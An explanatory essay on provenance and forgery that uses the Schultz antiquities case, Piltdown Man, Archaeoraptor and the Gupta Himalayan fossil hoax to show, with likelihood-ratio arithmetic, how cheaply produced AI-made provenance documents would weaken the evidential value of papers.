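# What fossil and antiquities forgery predicts for markets full of AI-made provenance

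## What provenance is and why cheap forgery changes its worth

Provenance is the documented history of an object's origin and ownership. For an ancient vase or a fossil, it includes records such as excavation notes, export licences, invoices, letters from former owners, auction catalogues and old photographs. Buyers, curators and scholars use these records to judge whether the object is genuine and whether the seller has a right to sell it. The best provenance is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the object from its discovery until now. Many ancient objects on the market don't have anything close to a complete record.

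An object's findspot, which American archaeologists usually call its provenience, is the exact place where it was found and, for a fossil, the rock layer it came from. Palaeontologists need the layer because it usually gives the fossil's age, and archaeologists need the grave or room because of everything else that lay in it. Gerstenblith (2020) points out in *Provenience and Provenance Intersecting with International Law in the Market for Antiquities* that once looters have dug up a piece without taking notes, scholars can learn only from the object itself.

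The findspot also determines which country's law applies, and an object's appearance is a poor guide to where it was found. Potters around Athens made the black- and red-figured vases of the sixth and fifth centuries BCE, yet most of the best-preserved ones were found in Italy. The Roman Empire at various times covered about 40 modern countries, and in early 2020 the United States restricted imports of archaeological material from ten of them. An importer with an undocumented Roman bronze therefore has a motive to claim it came from one of the other 30 or so.

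### Fake objects and false histories

A forgery is an object or document made or altered to pass as something it is not. A false provenance is an invented origin or ownership history, and the object it goes with may be fake or genuine. Sellers of fakes invent a history to make the piece look old, and Gerstenblith notes that sellers of looted antiquities may invent one to make a real piece look legal.

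A well-known example of false papers for a real antiquity is the case of Frederick Schultz, a New York dealer convicted in 2002 of conspiring to receive stolen Egyptian antiquities. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Schultz* (2003), his British partner Jonathan Tokeley Parry smuggled a sculpted head of the pharaoh Amenhotep III out of Egypt under a plastic coating that made it look like a cheap souvenir. The two men then invented a 1920s English private collection, the "Thomas Alcock Collection", and Parry put labels on the head in the style of that decade. Schultz bought the head from Parry for $800,000 and sold it in 1992 for $1.2 million. The two men also added a $672 vase to the collection because they thought a few minor pieces would make it more believable.

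Two of the other sculptures in the scheme were fakes, and one of them fooled even Parry until testing exposed it. The scheme therefore used the same invented collection for both real and fake pieces. A buyer who trusted the label on the Amenhotep head would have been right about its age but wrong about its ownership, and no laboratory test could have revealed that error.

Dealers kept inventing provenances after Schultz went to prison. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against Erdal Dere, who ran the Manhattan gallery Fortuna Fine Arts, and his associate Faisal Khan, for a years-long scheme to sell antiquities with false provenances. Lee (2026) reported in *Indicted Art Fraudster Faisal Khan Pled and Got Time Served* that by June 2026 Khan had pleaded guilty and been sentenced to time served, and the court had accepted Dere's guilty plea.

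### Who relies on provenance, and why 1970

Dealers and auction houses need provenance to sell objects, and insurers need to know what they are covering. People also need to identify objects correctly for loans, inheritance and tax (Bandle 2015, *Fake or Fortune?*), and judges consider an object's identity when a sale is disputed in court. Scholars use provenance to decide what they can safely study. The Archaeological Institute of America (AIA) wants reviewers of exhibitions and books to note any object that its owner acquired after 30 December 1973 without evidence of earlier documentation or legal export.

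Courts and customs officers need to know the country where an object was found as well as who has owned it. Gerstenblith explains that a US court will treat an undocumented antiquity as a foreign state's stolen property only if it is satisfied, among other things, that the object came out of the ground inside that state's borders and was still there when the state's ownership law took effect (1983 in Egypt's case). In Germany, if an object may have left another treaty state after 2007, officials presume that it left illegally unless the importer can produce papers.

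The key date for museums is November 1970, when UNESCO (1970), the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a convention against the illicit import, export and transfer of cultural property. The convention binds states, and museums took decades to turn its date into a buying rule. The 2004 guidelines of the Association of Art Museum Directors (AAMD), which works mainly in North America, still allowed purchases of objects with ten years of provenance. AAMD dropped that provision in 2008. Under its *Guidelines on the Acquisition of Archaeological Material and Ancient Art* (2013), a museum normally should not acquire an ancient work unless research shows that it was outside its probable country of modern discovery before 17 November 1970 or left that country legally afterwards. (The treaty's own text gives 14 November as the day of adoption.) The museums' rule is stricter than the law in several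 respects. The American Association of Museums adopted the same threshold in 2008, about two months after AAMD did, ArtsJournal (2008) reported.

AAMD's stated aim is to avoid giving looters a direct and material incentive. A ten-year rule does this poorly, because a dealer can keep a freshly looted piece in storage until the ten years have passed. A fixed cutoff date removes that option. Money paid for a statue that left Italy in 1955 is also unlikely to reach anyone looting there now.

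But the fixed date made letters, invoices and snapshots from before 1970 especially valuable as evidence. The Thomas Alcock Collection, supposedly dating from the 1920s, would have met the cutoff with some forty years to spare. AAMD also allows exceptions for objects without full papers. A museum may make an "informed judgment" from past exhibitions, publications and the record of previous owners, provided that it posts the object, its provenance and its reasons for the exception on a public registry. This at least gives a source country or a sceptical scholar the chance to object.

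### The three older checks

People who check records first look for anachronisms, features that did not exist at the document's claimed date. They then compare the papers with a source the seller does not control, such as a published catalogue or a museum archive. The strongest version is the issuer check, in which a buyer asks the supposed issuer to confirm the document against its own records. This check fails when nobody is left to ask. In an American fake art case covered by The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said the defendants deliberately named galleries and companies that had closed so that buyers could not verify the ownership claims. Victims lost at least $2 million.

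A physical test is a laboratory measurement of the object itself, such as a scan, dating or chemical analysis. It can detect a pigment too modern for the object's claimed age, or give a radiocarbon date for the animal whose skin became the parchment. Failing a test can be nearly decisive, but passing one is weaker evidence because forgers can work on old material. Fedeli, in *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery?*, describes a supposedly early Qur'an fragment at Stanford whose maker had reused old parchment. Its letter shapes and word breaks, which no early scribe would have used, showed that it was forged. Many objects are never tested in a laboratory, since auction houses, according to Bandle, commission technical analysis only occasionally and rely mostly on visual inspection and documents.

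In practice, expert judgement usually comes first. A specialist compares the piece with a reference set of accepted genuine examples and forms a view on whether it belongs. Bandle complains that the art market tends to recognise a single authority for each artist, whose word overrides dissent and who may have a financial interest in the answer. Scholars also disagree about how far the reference sets can be trusted. The art historian Elizabeth Marlowe, whom Gerstenblith quotes, holds that no one can be certain of a work without a recorded findspot, however famous it is or however long a museum has had it. The anthropologist Rosemary Joyce is less strict. She accepts marble vases from Honduras that collectors acquired before scholars had published the type and before it became popular on the market, when there was little reason to fake one.

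Experts can also condemn a genuine piece. A manuscript that Agnes Smith-Lewis acquired in 1895, now in Cambridge University Library, later fell under suspicion because of its link with her co-editor, Alphonse Mingana. He lived in Birmingham, and the argument was that this industrial city had the technical means to produce a fake. The manuscript in fact came from Saint Catherine's monastery in Sinai, as Fedeli's research helped to establish about a century later. Fedeli, following Umberto Eco, thinks that experts have strong arguments for identifying forgeries but weaker ones for proving authenticity. Bandle thinks that none of the three checks is sufficient by itself.

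### What papers are worth, in numbers

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a piece of evidence accompanies genuine objects than fakes. Forensic scientists use it to report the strength of their findings, and Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, sets out the rule for applying it, the odds form of Bayes' rule. For papers and antiquities the rule reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{papers})}{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{papers})}=\frac{P(\text{papers}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{papers}\mid\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}$$

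The left side is the odds that the object is genuine after the buyer has seen the papers. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, and the last fraction is the odds before the buyer saw the papers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one object in five is genuine, and that papers accompany 90% of genuine pieces and 5% of fakes. Of 1,000 objects, 180 of the 200 genuine ones and 40 of the 800 fakes have papers. The chance that a documented piece is genuine is therefore 180 in 220, or about 82%, up from 20% before considering the papers. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the starting odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, to 18 × 0.25 = 4.5.

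If 60% of the fakes have papers and nothing else changes, there are 480 documented fakes alongside the 180 documented genuine pieces. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and papers raise the chance that a piece is genuine only to about 27%.

| Share of fakes with papers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a documented piece is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
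| 90% | 1 | 20% |

The buyer's confidence falls fastest while few fakes have papers. It drops thirteen points as the share of fakes with papers rises from 5% to 10%, but only seven as the share rises from 60% to 90%. At 90%, the papers no longer help the buyer tell genuine pieces from fakes. Their likelihood ratio is then 1, and the *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) calls such evidence "completely non-informative".

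Missing papers still count against an object, though. In the 60% market, 20 genuine pieces and 320 fakes lack papers, so an undocumented piece has about a 6% chance of being real. Buyers would be right to keep asking for papers even though they prove very little, and the owner of a genuine but undocumented piece would still be tempted to forge them.

Adding documents to the file doesn't help much. Two independent documents with ratios of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 2.25, but ten letters from one forger are hardly independent. To get back to 82% in the 60% market, the buyer needs a separate check with a ratio of 12. That is modest by forensic standards, since Cuellar reports that a ratio of 50 is only "moderate" support on the European forensic institutes' scale.

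The starting odds matter just as much. Cuellar works through a murder case in which a zip fastener's pull tab, found in the defendant's yard, matched the victim's jacket with a likelihood ratio of 101. The odds that it came from that jacket were still only about one in five million, because the state had about five million matching tabs. Nobody knows the starting odds for antiquities. Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum of Art, estimated that 40% of the roughly 50,000 works he had examined there were fakes or as good as fakes, including misattributed and over-restored pieces, according to Harvard Magazine. If 60% of pieces were genuine at the start, a buyer with the weakened papers would have a 69% chance of getting a genuine piece, instead of 27%.

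### Synthetic provenance

The invented 5% reflects the work involved in forging provenance. Parry had to make labels that looked seventy years old and restore a sculpture by an outdated method, and most sellers of fakes would not have done that for a cheap piece. Generative AI removes much of that work, at least for anything a buyer will see only as a scan or photograph. Synthetic provenance is false or unfounded provenance evidence (documents, images or records) produced with generative AI, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Insurers have already reported AI-made papers.

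The last part of the definition is there because a collector can ask a chatbot who once owned a vase, get an invented answer and pass it on in good faith. Fedeli treats a claimant's intentions as a separate question from whether the object is authentic. Intentions don't affect the arithmetic above either, since an honest mistake attached to a fake lowers the likelihood ratio as much as a lie does.

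### The forgeries nobody caught

Everything known about past forgery comes from detected cases. Muchnic (2005) quotes Theodore Rousseau, once chief curator of the Metropolitan Museum, as saying that people can discuss only the bad forgeries, since "the good ones are still hanging on the walls". Nobody can replace the invented 5% with a measured figure, because the known fakes with papers come only from those that failed.

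The same bias makes the checks look more reliable than they are. A laboratory test gets credit for each fake it exposes, but nobody counts the fakes that passed it and now sit in collections as genuine. Because exposure often takes years, the AI-made papers discovered by 2026 are probably the careless ones. Even a solved case can mislead about which check worked. In the Schultz trial, the government introduced many of the two men's own letters as evidence, and the court mentioned no buyer who recognized the labels as fake in its statement of the facts.

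## Piltdown Man and Archaeoraptor: false fossils made from real bones

Piltdown Man, a supposed human ancestor from Sussex in southern England, passed as genuine from 1912 until experts exposed it in 1953. Archaeoraptor, a supposed link between dinosaurs and birds, was exposed about two months after *National Geographic* magazine presented it in October 1999. Both forgeries combined real bones that didn't belong together, and the claim about where the Piltdown bones were found was also false.

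### A trusted finder and a second site

Charles Dawson was a country solicitor and a respected amateur collector. Hazell (1959), in *The Elimination of Piltdown Man*, notes that he collected for the British Museum and was a Fellow of both the Geological Society and the Society of Antiquaries. In February 1912 he wrote to Arthur Smith Woodward, the museum's keeper of geology, about a thick piece of skull he said he had found. That December the two men announced a new species from a gravel pit near Piltdown, *Eoanthropus dawsoni*, with a human-like braincase and an ape-like lower jaw. Animal fossils and stone tools from the same gravel made it look very old.

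According to De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues (2016), in *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created 'Piltdown man'*, British scientists expected a missing link to have a large brain and an ape-like face, and Dawson would have known this. Scientists in 1912 also had very few fossils of early humans to compare with Piltdown Man, so they could hardly rule out an odd combination of features.

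Several anatomists still thought that a human skull and an ape's jaw had ended up in the same gravel by accident. Woodward's supporters pointed to the two molars in the jaw, which had the flat wear of human teeth. In August 1913 the anatomist Arthur Keith ridiculed Woodward's reconstruction of the skull at a medical congress. Less than three weeks later the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who was helping at the pit, found a canine tooth that closely resembled the model tooth Woodward had put into the reconstruction. In 1915 Dawson reported another molar and more skull fragments from a second site about two miles away. He never revealed its exact location, and nobody else is known to have had a direct part in the finds there.

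The second site won over some of the doubters. *Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues, 1955) lists it among the strongest arguments for Woodward's view, since a chance mixture of ape and human bones was unlikely to happen twice. This was good reasoning against the doubters' explanation, which was a chance mixture. But how strongly a second find supports a genuine species depends on which alternative it is compared with.

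Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine species had a one in ten chance of producing a second find within three years, and that a second accidental mixture had a one in a thousand chance. The second find would then be 100 times as likely if the species were genuine, which is strong evidence against an accident. But suppose a forger who had seen the criticism and wanted to answer it would plant a second find half the time. The find would then be only a fifth as likely from a genuine species as from a forger (0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2), so it should have made people slightly more suspicious of forgery. Corroboration from the person who supplied the original evidence cannot rule out that this person is lying.

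The anthropologist Aleš Hrdlička suggested in 1922 that the second site's molar had come from the first site, through some mistake. Woodward denied this. Hans Weinert suggested in 1933 that the second site's frontal bone belonged to the first skull. Later tests supported both sceptics, although neither man's explanation involved fraud.

### Casts, X-rays and missed clues

The museum generally kept the original bones locked away and showed them to only a few people, so most anatomists worked from casts. A cast reproduces the shape of a tooth but not its chemistry or the white dentine under its stain. De Groote and colleagues think that wider access to the originals might have exposed the hoax earlier.

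That is plausible, but people with good evidence missed the forgery too. In 1916 a dentist named Lyne pointed out that the canine's root was wide open, as in a young animal, while its crown had the heavy wear of an old one. Arthur Underwood, a well-known dental anatomist who had taken the X-rays, rejected the objection, and Keith sided with him. In 1925 a museum scientist, Arthur Hopwood, found that the jaw was less dense than the skull bones. In 1948 the museum geologist Kenneth Oakley sampled the teeth and saw pure white dentine under an extremely thin brown surface. None of these observations led anyone to investigate fraud at the time.

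The museum had reasons for its caution. W. N. Edwards, the keeper of geology in 1953, wrote that an earlier generation's reluctance to allow drilling and acid treatment had saved many fossils for better methods. But measuring the protein content of the jaw, which would have been the most revealing test, required a sample of the bone.

### What the fluorine test could and could not detect

Buried bone slowly absorbs fluorine from its surroundings, so older bones in a deposit generally contain more of it. The rate varies from place to place, so the test can compare bones from one site but cannot give their age in years. Linda Hall Library's *Kenneth Oakley* describes his first use of the test in 1948. The Swanscombe skull bones contained about 2% fluorine, while the Galley Hill skeleton, supposedly of similar age, contained only a fraction of one percent. The skeleton had therefore been buried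 later, in older sediment.

In 1949 Oakley tested the Piltdown remains. The skull bones gave readings between 0.1% and 0.4%, the jaw about 0.2%, and the teeth less than 0.1%. The probable error on samples that small was about 0.2 percentage points, as large as the jaw's entire reading. The results were good enough to rule out Woodward's Early Pleistocene date, but not to distinguish a fossil from a modern bone. The 1950 paper nevertheless concluded that the skull and jaw were "of the same age" (Clark University's Piltdown archive reproduces the passage), and for about three years a real physical test appeared to support the forgery.

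The new date also made Piltdown Man much harder to believe in. By then scientists had found early human fossils in Africa, China and Indonesia, and none combined a human braincase with an ape's jaw. Joseph Weiner, an Oxford anthropologist, reasoned that if the braincase and jaw were unlikely to have come from one creature or to have ended up together by chance, somebody must have faked the jaw. He filed down and stained chimpanzee molars, and they looked very like the Piltdown ones. The museum's scientists then re-examined everything, this time looking for forgery. Under a microscope they saw fine scratches on the canine and on the molar from the second site, like those an abrasive would leave.

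Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark (1953), in *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem*, reported new measurements made on larger samples with a more accurate method. They also measured nitrogen, which comes from bone protein and declines as a buried bone ages.

| Sample | Fluorine (%) | Nitrogen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skull, first site | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Frontal bone, second site | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Occipital bone, second site | 0.03 | 0.6 |
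| Jaw bone | below 0.03 | 3.9 |
| Molar in the jaw | below 0.04 | 4.3 |
| Canine | below 0.03 | 5.1 |
| Molar, second site | below 0.01 | 4.2 |
| Modern chimpanzee molar | below 0.06 | 3.2 |

Fresh bone contains about 4.1% nitrogen, so the jaw was practically fresh. The table also shows why one test was not enough. The second site's occipital bone (from the back of the skull) has almost as little fluorine as the jaw, and only its low nitrogen marks it as old. Conversely, a woolly rhinoceros bone that had lain in clay under the City of London still had 3.4% nitrogen, close to the jaw's level, but its fluorine was high, at 1.1%. Low fluorine together with high nitrogen identifies a recent bone.

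Other evidence pointed to deliberate staining. Iron had coloured the skull fragments all the way through, but in the jaw it was mostly on the surface. Dawson had told Woodward that he dipped the first skull pieces in a dichromate solution to harden them. The jaw also contained chromium, although it was dug up later in Woodward's presence, and nobody could easily have treated it after that without his knowledge. The chromium must therefore have been there before the jaw was dug up, presumably because someone had stained it to match the skull.

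By 1955 the museum had shown that the animal fossils had been planted too. Three pieces of elephant tooth gave 175 to 355 counts per minute in a radioactivity test. Comparable teeth from nearly a dozen sites in Europe and Asia gave 28 at most, but one from Ichkeul in Tunisia gave 195. The pieces were genuine fossils, probably from North Africa, with a false findspot. The museum's director, Gavin de Beer, wrote in the introduction to the 1955 report that none of the finds genuinely came from Piltdown. He also predicted that the new methods would make a similar forgery virtually impossible.

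### The 2016 reanalysis

De Groote and colleagues re-examined the bones using DNA sequencing and micro-CT scans (detailed three-dimensional X-rays). They recovered 127 base pairs of mitochondrial DNA from the canine and from the second site's molar, but no DNA from the jaw. The two sequences matched, and their closest relatives were orang-utans from Borneo, probably from south-west Sarawak. Scans of the surface between enamel and dentine, which filing the crown doesn't alter, linked the molars in the jaw with the loose molar from the second site. The canine's root also fitted an animal of the jaw's age.

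The team concluded that one orang-utan very probably supplied the ape material for both sites. Neither line of evidence proves this alone, because relatives can share a mitochondrial sequence and similar teeth can come from different animals. Together they suggest that the finds at the second site were left over from the first. The human material came from at least two people, possibly medieval, but attempts to extract DNA and get new radiocarbon dates from it failed.

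The scans also showed the same workmanship at both sites. Someone had packed gravel into cavities in the bones and teeth, plugged the openings with small pebbles, and used the same kind of putty for repairs. The researchers take this as evidence of a single forger, most likely Dawson, who also forged other objects. They leave open whether he acted alone, which seems right, because the uniform technique shows that one person probably did the work but doesn't show whether anyone else knew about it.

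### How a CT scan takes a fossil apart

Archaeoraptor came from Liaoning Province in north-eastern China, where farmers dug up fossils and sold them to dealers. An investigation that *National Geographic* published in October 2000 traced it to a farmer who found an incomplete toothed bird in 1997 and cemented on a tail and legs he had found nearby. Someone smuggled the slab out of China, and it sold in the United States for $80,000. Padian (2000), in *Feathers, Fakes, and Fossil Dealers*, says that it came through the Tucson Gem and Mineral Show in Arizona and that a backer bought it for the Dinosaur Museum in Blanding, Utah, a small museum run by Stephen and Sylvia Czerkas.

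The Czerkases brought in Philip Currie, a dinosaur specialist at Canada's Royal Tyrrell Museum. In March 1999 he noticed that the two feet were mirror images and that nothing connected the tail to the body. A National Geographic Society grant to Currie paid for a scan, which Richard Ketcham did at the University of Texas between 29 July and 4 August.

Computed tomography (CT) sends X-rays through an object from many angles, and a computer turns the readings into cross-sections. Dense material appears bright and air appears dark. The Texas scan produced 422 slices, each a millimetre thick, from the nose to the tip of the tail. Rowe, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *X-ray computed tomography datasets for forensic analysis of vertebrate fossils*, explain how they use such slices on a broken slab:

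1. They combine the slices into a three-dimensional model and trace every fracture on the surface, which gives a map of the separate pieces.
2. For each pair of neighbours they compare thickness, density and the shape of the two broken faces. Pieces of one original slab should agree on all three.
3. They check whether a bone, or a worm's burrow in the rock, continues from one piece into the next.
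4. They look for grout, which is less dense than the rock and full of air bubbles. A seam of grout between badly matching edges is a sign that somebody brought the pieces together.
5. They compare the ages of the fractures. Some cracks in the Archaeoraptor rock formed long ago, and groundwater left a dense mineral along their edges that shows up as a bright stripe. A piece with a striped edge next to a piece without one is a mismatch.

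This is much like doing a jigsaw in three dimensions, and it makes forgery harder because the forger has to match the hidden edges as well as the visible surface.

The surface layer, 4 to 10 millimetres thick, consisted of 88 pieces set in grout over a solid backing slab. The front half of the bird was on 23 pieces that lay in their natural positions. Another 26 carried the leg and tail bones, and none had a verifiable natural join to the bird. The remaining 39 were shims, pieces of filler rock with no bone or only stray fragments. What looked like a left and a right foot were two halves of a single right foot, separated when the shale was split. The tail, in five pieces on thin flakes of rock, belonged to a small flightless dinosaur. The slab combined at least two species and between two and five specimens.

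A large share of filler isn't by itself a sign of fraud. The Texas team also scanned a *Confuciusornis*, an early bird from the same province, and found that its surface consisted of 81 pieces. Shims made up 55 of these, a larger share than in Archaeoraptor, but 22 pieces held most of one real skeleton in its natural pose. The other four contained bone that did not verifiably belong to that skeleton. Two of them, at the back of the jaw, created an opening much larger than normal for the species. A scientist who trusted the surface could have described that opening as a new feature, whether the repairer was careless or dishonest.

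The Texas CT scans did not show feathers, because their traces are too thin. Bone and rock in Archaeoraptor had overlapping densities, so the team could not digitally separate the skeleton from the rock as they had with *Confuciusornis*. CT also establishes only whether the pieces belong together, not where they were found. The team's third specimen, a small mammal called *Jeholodens*, was nearly perfect, but an unknown collector had found it, and its place of discovery was known only from a report.

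### Why the warning did not stop publication

Timothy Rowe, who led the Texas work, told the Czerkases on 2 August 1999 that the whole could be a fraud. That was more than ten weeks before the press conference. According to the magazine's later investigation, Currie's own preparator examined the slab in September and concluded that it contained at least three specimens, which the Czerkases angrily denied. Currie didn't pass the problem on to *National Geographic*. (Rowe and colleagues give a different account of the preparation work and write that it failed to reveal the composite.)

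Meanwhile the researchers submitted a paper to *Nature*, with Rowe and Currie among the co-authors. It mentioned that a leg and the tail were counterparts set into the main slab, but presented the animal as a bird with a dinosaur's tail. *Nature* rejected it on 20 August because *National Geographic* would not delay its issue, which left too little time for peer review. *Science* then rejected it after two reviewers raised concerns about smuggling and tampering. Christopher Sloan, the art editor who wrote the *National Geographic* article, said the Czerkases never told the magazine about the rejections.

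Padian adds that the magazine had received mixed advice. Some advisers doubted the specimen, while others had heard, wrongly, that someone had settled the doubts. The editors decided not to kill the story at the last moment. Padian calls this "a journalistic problem, not a scientific problem", and both journals' checks did work. But his verdict understates the scientists' responsibility, since several of the people who knew about the scan had put their names to the manuscript. Rowe's warning went first to the museum directors, who had the most to lose from it, and nobody had to show the scan result to the publisher.

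Another fossil exposed the hoax. Xu Xing, a Beijing palaeontologist on the team, first saw the specimen in October 1999 and thought its tail resembled one he was studying. He went to Liaoning, talked to dealers and found a small dinosaur whose tail was the mirror image of Archaeoraptor's, down to two matching yellow stains. On 20 December he told Sloan and his co-authors that the fossil was a fake. Currie told Science News, in *All mixed up over birds and dinosaurs*, that it was "the craziest thing I've ever been involved with". *Nature* did not publish the scan results until March 2001, when *Forensic palaeontology* (Rowe, Ketcham and colleagues, 2001) described how the forgery was built.

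### Forty-one years and two months

Archaeoraptor was exposed faster than Piltdown partly because instruments had improved, since nobody in 1912 could look inside a slab without breaking it. But instruments don't explain all of the difference. Chemists had published fluorine measurements of old bone in the 1890s, dentists could X-ray the Piltdown teeth, and anyone with the originals and a microscope could have seen the scratches. Until 1953, nobody had both proposed that Piltdown was a forgery and had permission to test for it. De Beer was right that later laboratories could catch this kind of forgery, but Archaeoraptor shows that a laboratory result doesn't help if the publisher never sees it.

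Competing evidence also mattered. Piltdown had no counterpart that could turn up, because the rest of the orang-utan had presumably been put away or thrown out. De Groote and colleagues searched two London collections for a missing specimen without success. Archaeoraptor came from a busy fossil trade that sold the other half of the same tail to someone else. The farmer who made it probably wanted a better price and had no reason to hide every trace. Dawson, if he was the forger, controlled all the evidence and kept adding to it as critics raised objections.

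Both forgeries also did some damage after people stopped believing in them. Opponents of the idea that birds descend from dinosaurs used Archaeoraptor to discredit the whole field, even though, as Padian points out, the case for that descent never rested on it. Scientists also had to work out what the genuine parts were. The front half of Archaeoraptor came from a real fossil bird, now classed as *Yanornis*.

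### Later composites and the fossil trade

Researchers continue to find such cases in old collections. *Tridentinosaurus*, a lizard-like reptile that lived about 280 million years ago, was found in the Italian Alps in 1931. Palaeontologists were long most interested in what looked like its preserved skin, a dark body outline that they treated as evidence of the animal's shape. In 2024 Valentina Rossi and colleagues reported that the outline was paint, though some of the leg bones and a few small bony scales were real.

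A fossil turtle from Brazil's Santana rocks sat in a Zurich university collection for more than three decades, labelled only as a turtle. *A forged 'chimera' including the second specimen of the protostegid sea turtle* (Scheyer, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was partly faked. The team scanned it in 2014, but the dense rock gave the images poor contrast, so they also needed physical preparation to work out how it had been put together. The lower half was a block of sediment without any bones, which someone had glued to the fossil, using car body filler to make the whole look like a natural nodule. Pieces of a second turtle's shell, some of them inside out, filled the gaps. The main skeleton was real, and is the second known example of an early sea turtle called *Santanachelys*. Its skull, neck and shell belonged together, because the original rock ran unbroken between them.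 The team could not determine exactly which layer it came from, so its age remains tentative. Brazilian law has treated fossils as state property since 1942, and the turtle has gone back to a Brazilian university.

*Xenodens*, a marine lizard from Morocco's phosphate mines, is still in dispute. Nicholas Longrich and colleagues named it in 2021 from part of an upper jaw with blade-like teeth packed side by side, an arrangement unknown in related animals. In 2024 Henry Sharpe, Mark Powers and Michael Caldwell argued that the jaw might be a forgery, partly because two teeth appear to share one socket, whereas each tooth in these animals normally has its own. They asked for a CT scan. When scientists did not dig up a specimen themselves, a photograph is weak evidence of whether an odd feature is natural or the result of a repair.

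Padian blames the market for most of this. Villagers in China and Brazil earn little, and a complete or unusual skeleton sells for more than a broken one. A pterosaur that Padian helped to study reached a Beijing museum with the skull of a fossil bird stuck onto it. He mentions a rumoured $600,000 for a small American dinosaur and the more than eight million dollars paid at auction for the Field Museum's *Tyrannosaurus*. Commercial diggers also have reasons to skip the records that scientists need, because careful mapping takes time and adds nothing to the price, and competitors could use a precise locality to find the site. Padian proposes better cooperation between countries on export laws. He also likes the rule in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where experts must evaluate a find and the state can keep an important one in return for a finder's fee.

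Rowe and colleagues endorse the more direct remedy of requiring researchers to authenticate any fossil that scientists did not collect. They note that farmers reportedly dug up and reassembled many of the new Chinese specimens, including some holotypes, the individual specimens that define a species. They also publish their full scan data so that others can learn the method and check their conclusions.

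The rule would catch many composites, but only if editors insist on seeing the scan, since Archaeoraptor's owners had it scanned before publication. A scan also can't confirm where a fossil was found, so an intact specimen with an invented locality would pass. And the rule would have exempted the most important Piltdown finds, because Woodward was there when the jaw came out of the gravel and Teilhard found the canine during the excavation. In 1955, Weiner and colleagues wrote that one reason nobody had seriously considered fakery was that experienced palaeontologists had apparently dug up the evidence themselves.

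## The Himalayan fossil hoax: real specimens with invented localities

Most of the fossils that Vishwa Jit Gupta published were real, so a CT scan would have shown nothing wrong with them. Gupta, a geologist at Panjab University in Chandigarh, northern India, reported them over 25 years as finds from the Himalayas. Many had come from New York, Morocco, China and elsewhere, according to *The Himalayan fossil hoax* (Lalchhandama, 2024). Gupta had bought some and apparently stolen others. John Talent, the Australian palaeontologist who exposed him, wrote in the 1994 newsletter of the international Subcommission on Devonian Stratigraphy (SDS) that Gupta had produced 458 publications with 128 co-authors.

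### What an invented findspot destroys

A fossil with no known findspot still shows what an animal looked like, but geologists need the findspot to date rocks and to work out where animals lived when the continents were arranged differently.

Conodonts are tiny tooth-like fossils, most of them about a millimetre long or less, from the mouths of eel-like sea animals that died out about 200 million years ago. Geologists dissolve limestone in weak acid and pick the conodonts out of the residue under a microscope. Conodonts are especially useful for dating because their species spread widely and changed quickly, so a handful of them can date a rock. In the same SDS newsletter, S. L. Bai divided roughly 50 million years of South China's rocks into 53 conodont zones, or about one for every million years. Reporting conodonts from the wrong mountain therefore gives that mountain the wrong age.

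The hoax damaged the study of ancient geography. In 1980 Gupta and the American palaeontologist Gary Webster reported *Deltoblastus*, an extinct stalked sea animal, from Kashmir. It was already known from Timor, in south-east Asia, so they argued that India and Timor had once been closer together. Webster later concluded that the Kashmir locality was fraudulent and that the specimens had come from Timor. The fossils had been correctly identified, but the argument about the continents depended entirely on where they had been found.

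### Where the specimens came from

According to Brood's *Bluff och verklighet inom paleontologin* (1989), Gupta usually sent a colleague fossils with stated Himalayan localities, and the colleague described them. Gupta had asked Webster for teaching specimens, and in 1973 Webster sent him some conodonts. Webster believes that several of them were later published as finds from Ladakh, and that some of those were published again in 1986 as finds from Spiti, a different Himalayan district.

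Talent found that Gupta had also copied illustrations for his 1966 doctoral thesis from monographs that the British palaeontologist F. R. C. Reed published in 1908 and 1912.

Arun Deep Ahluwalia, a colleague of Gupta's at Panjab University, described an incident in which Gupta seemed to have planted fossils. In 1980 the Bulgarian specialist Kiril Budurov was about to examine some limestone residue in which Ahluwalia had seen no fossils. Gupta insisted on preparing it again, and it then contained plenty of conodonts. The three men published the find in 1982. After Talent's accusations, Ahluwalia processed the original rock and found no fossils. He had his own reputation to protect, but other people could repeat his test of the rock.

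### What gave it away

*An evaluation of the V. J. Gupta conodont papers* (Webster, Rexroad and Talent, 1993) contains the fullest published list of warning signs, an annotated bibliography of 118 papers. Many entries show the same few problems.

In 1967 Gupta and two British specialists, Frank Rhodes and R. L. Austin, reported Devonian conodonts, about 420 to 360 million years old, from Kashmir in *Nature*. Gilbert Klapper of the University of Iowa later recognised that the species list matched the fauna of the North Evans Limestone at Amsdell Creek, near Buffalo, New York. Two illustrated papers from 1975 had the same problem. Conodonts spread so widely that distant sites can share a few species, but a whole shared assemblage is much harder to explain. Klapper said he could not be completely certain that the fossils came from New York, only "as certain as I can be".

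Gupta reused photographs. One of the 1975 papers described conodonts from Phulchauki in Nepal, and the other used some of the same pictures for a second locality. At a 1987 conference, a scientist asked him how identical fossils could have been found 600 kilometres apart. Gupta also published photographs of the same specimen at different magnifications. The Geological Society of India identified one such pair because the same speck of foreign material was stuck to the fossil in both pictures.

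The rocks at the claimed localities did not match the fossils. At Kishtwar in Kashmir, where Gupta claimed Devonian conodonts, Talent and two Nepalese co-authors reported gneiss, a rock that forms under intense heat and pressure and does not preserve conodonts. A 1983 paper reported fossils of the Carnian age, part of the Triassic, from a pass on the Tibetan border. Udai Bassi of the Geological Survey of India had mapped the area and found no Carnian rocks on the Indian side. He added that neither the checkpoint register nor the villagers had any record of Gupta's visit.

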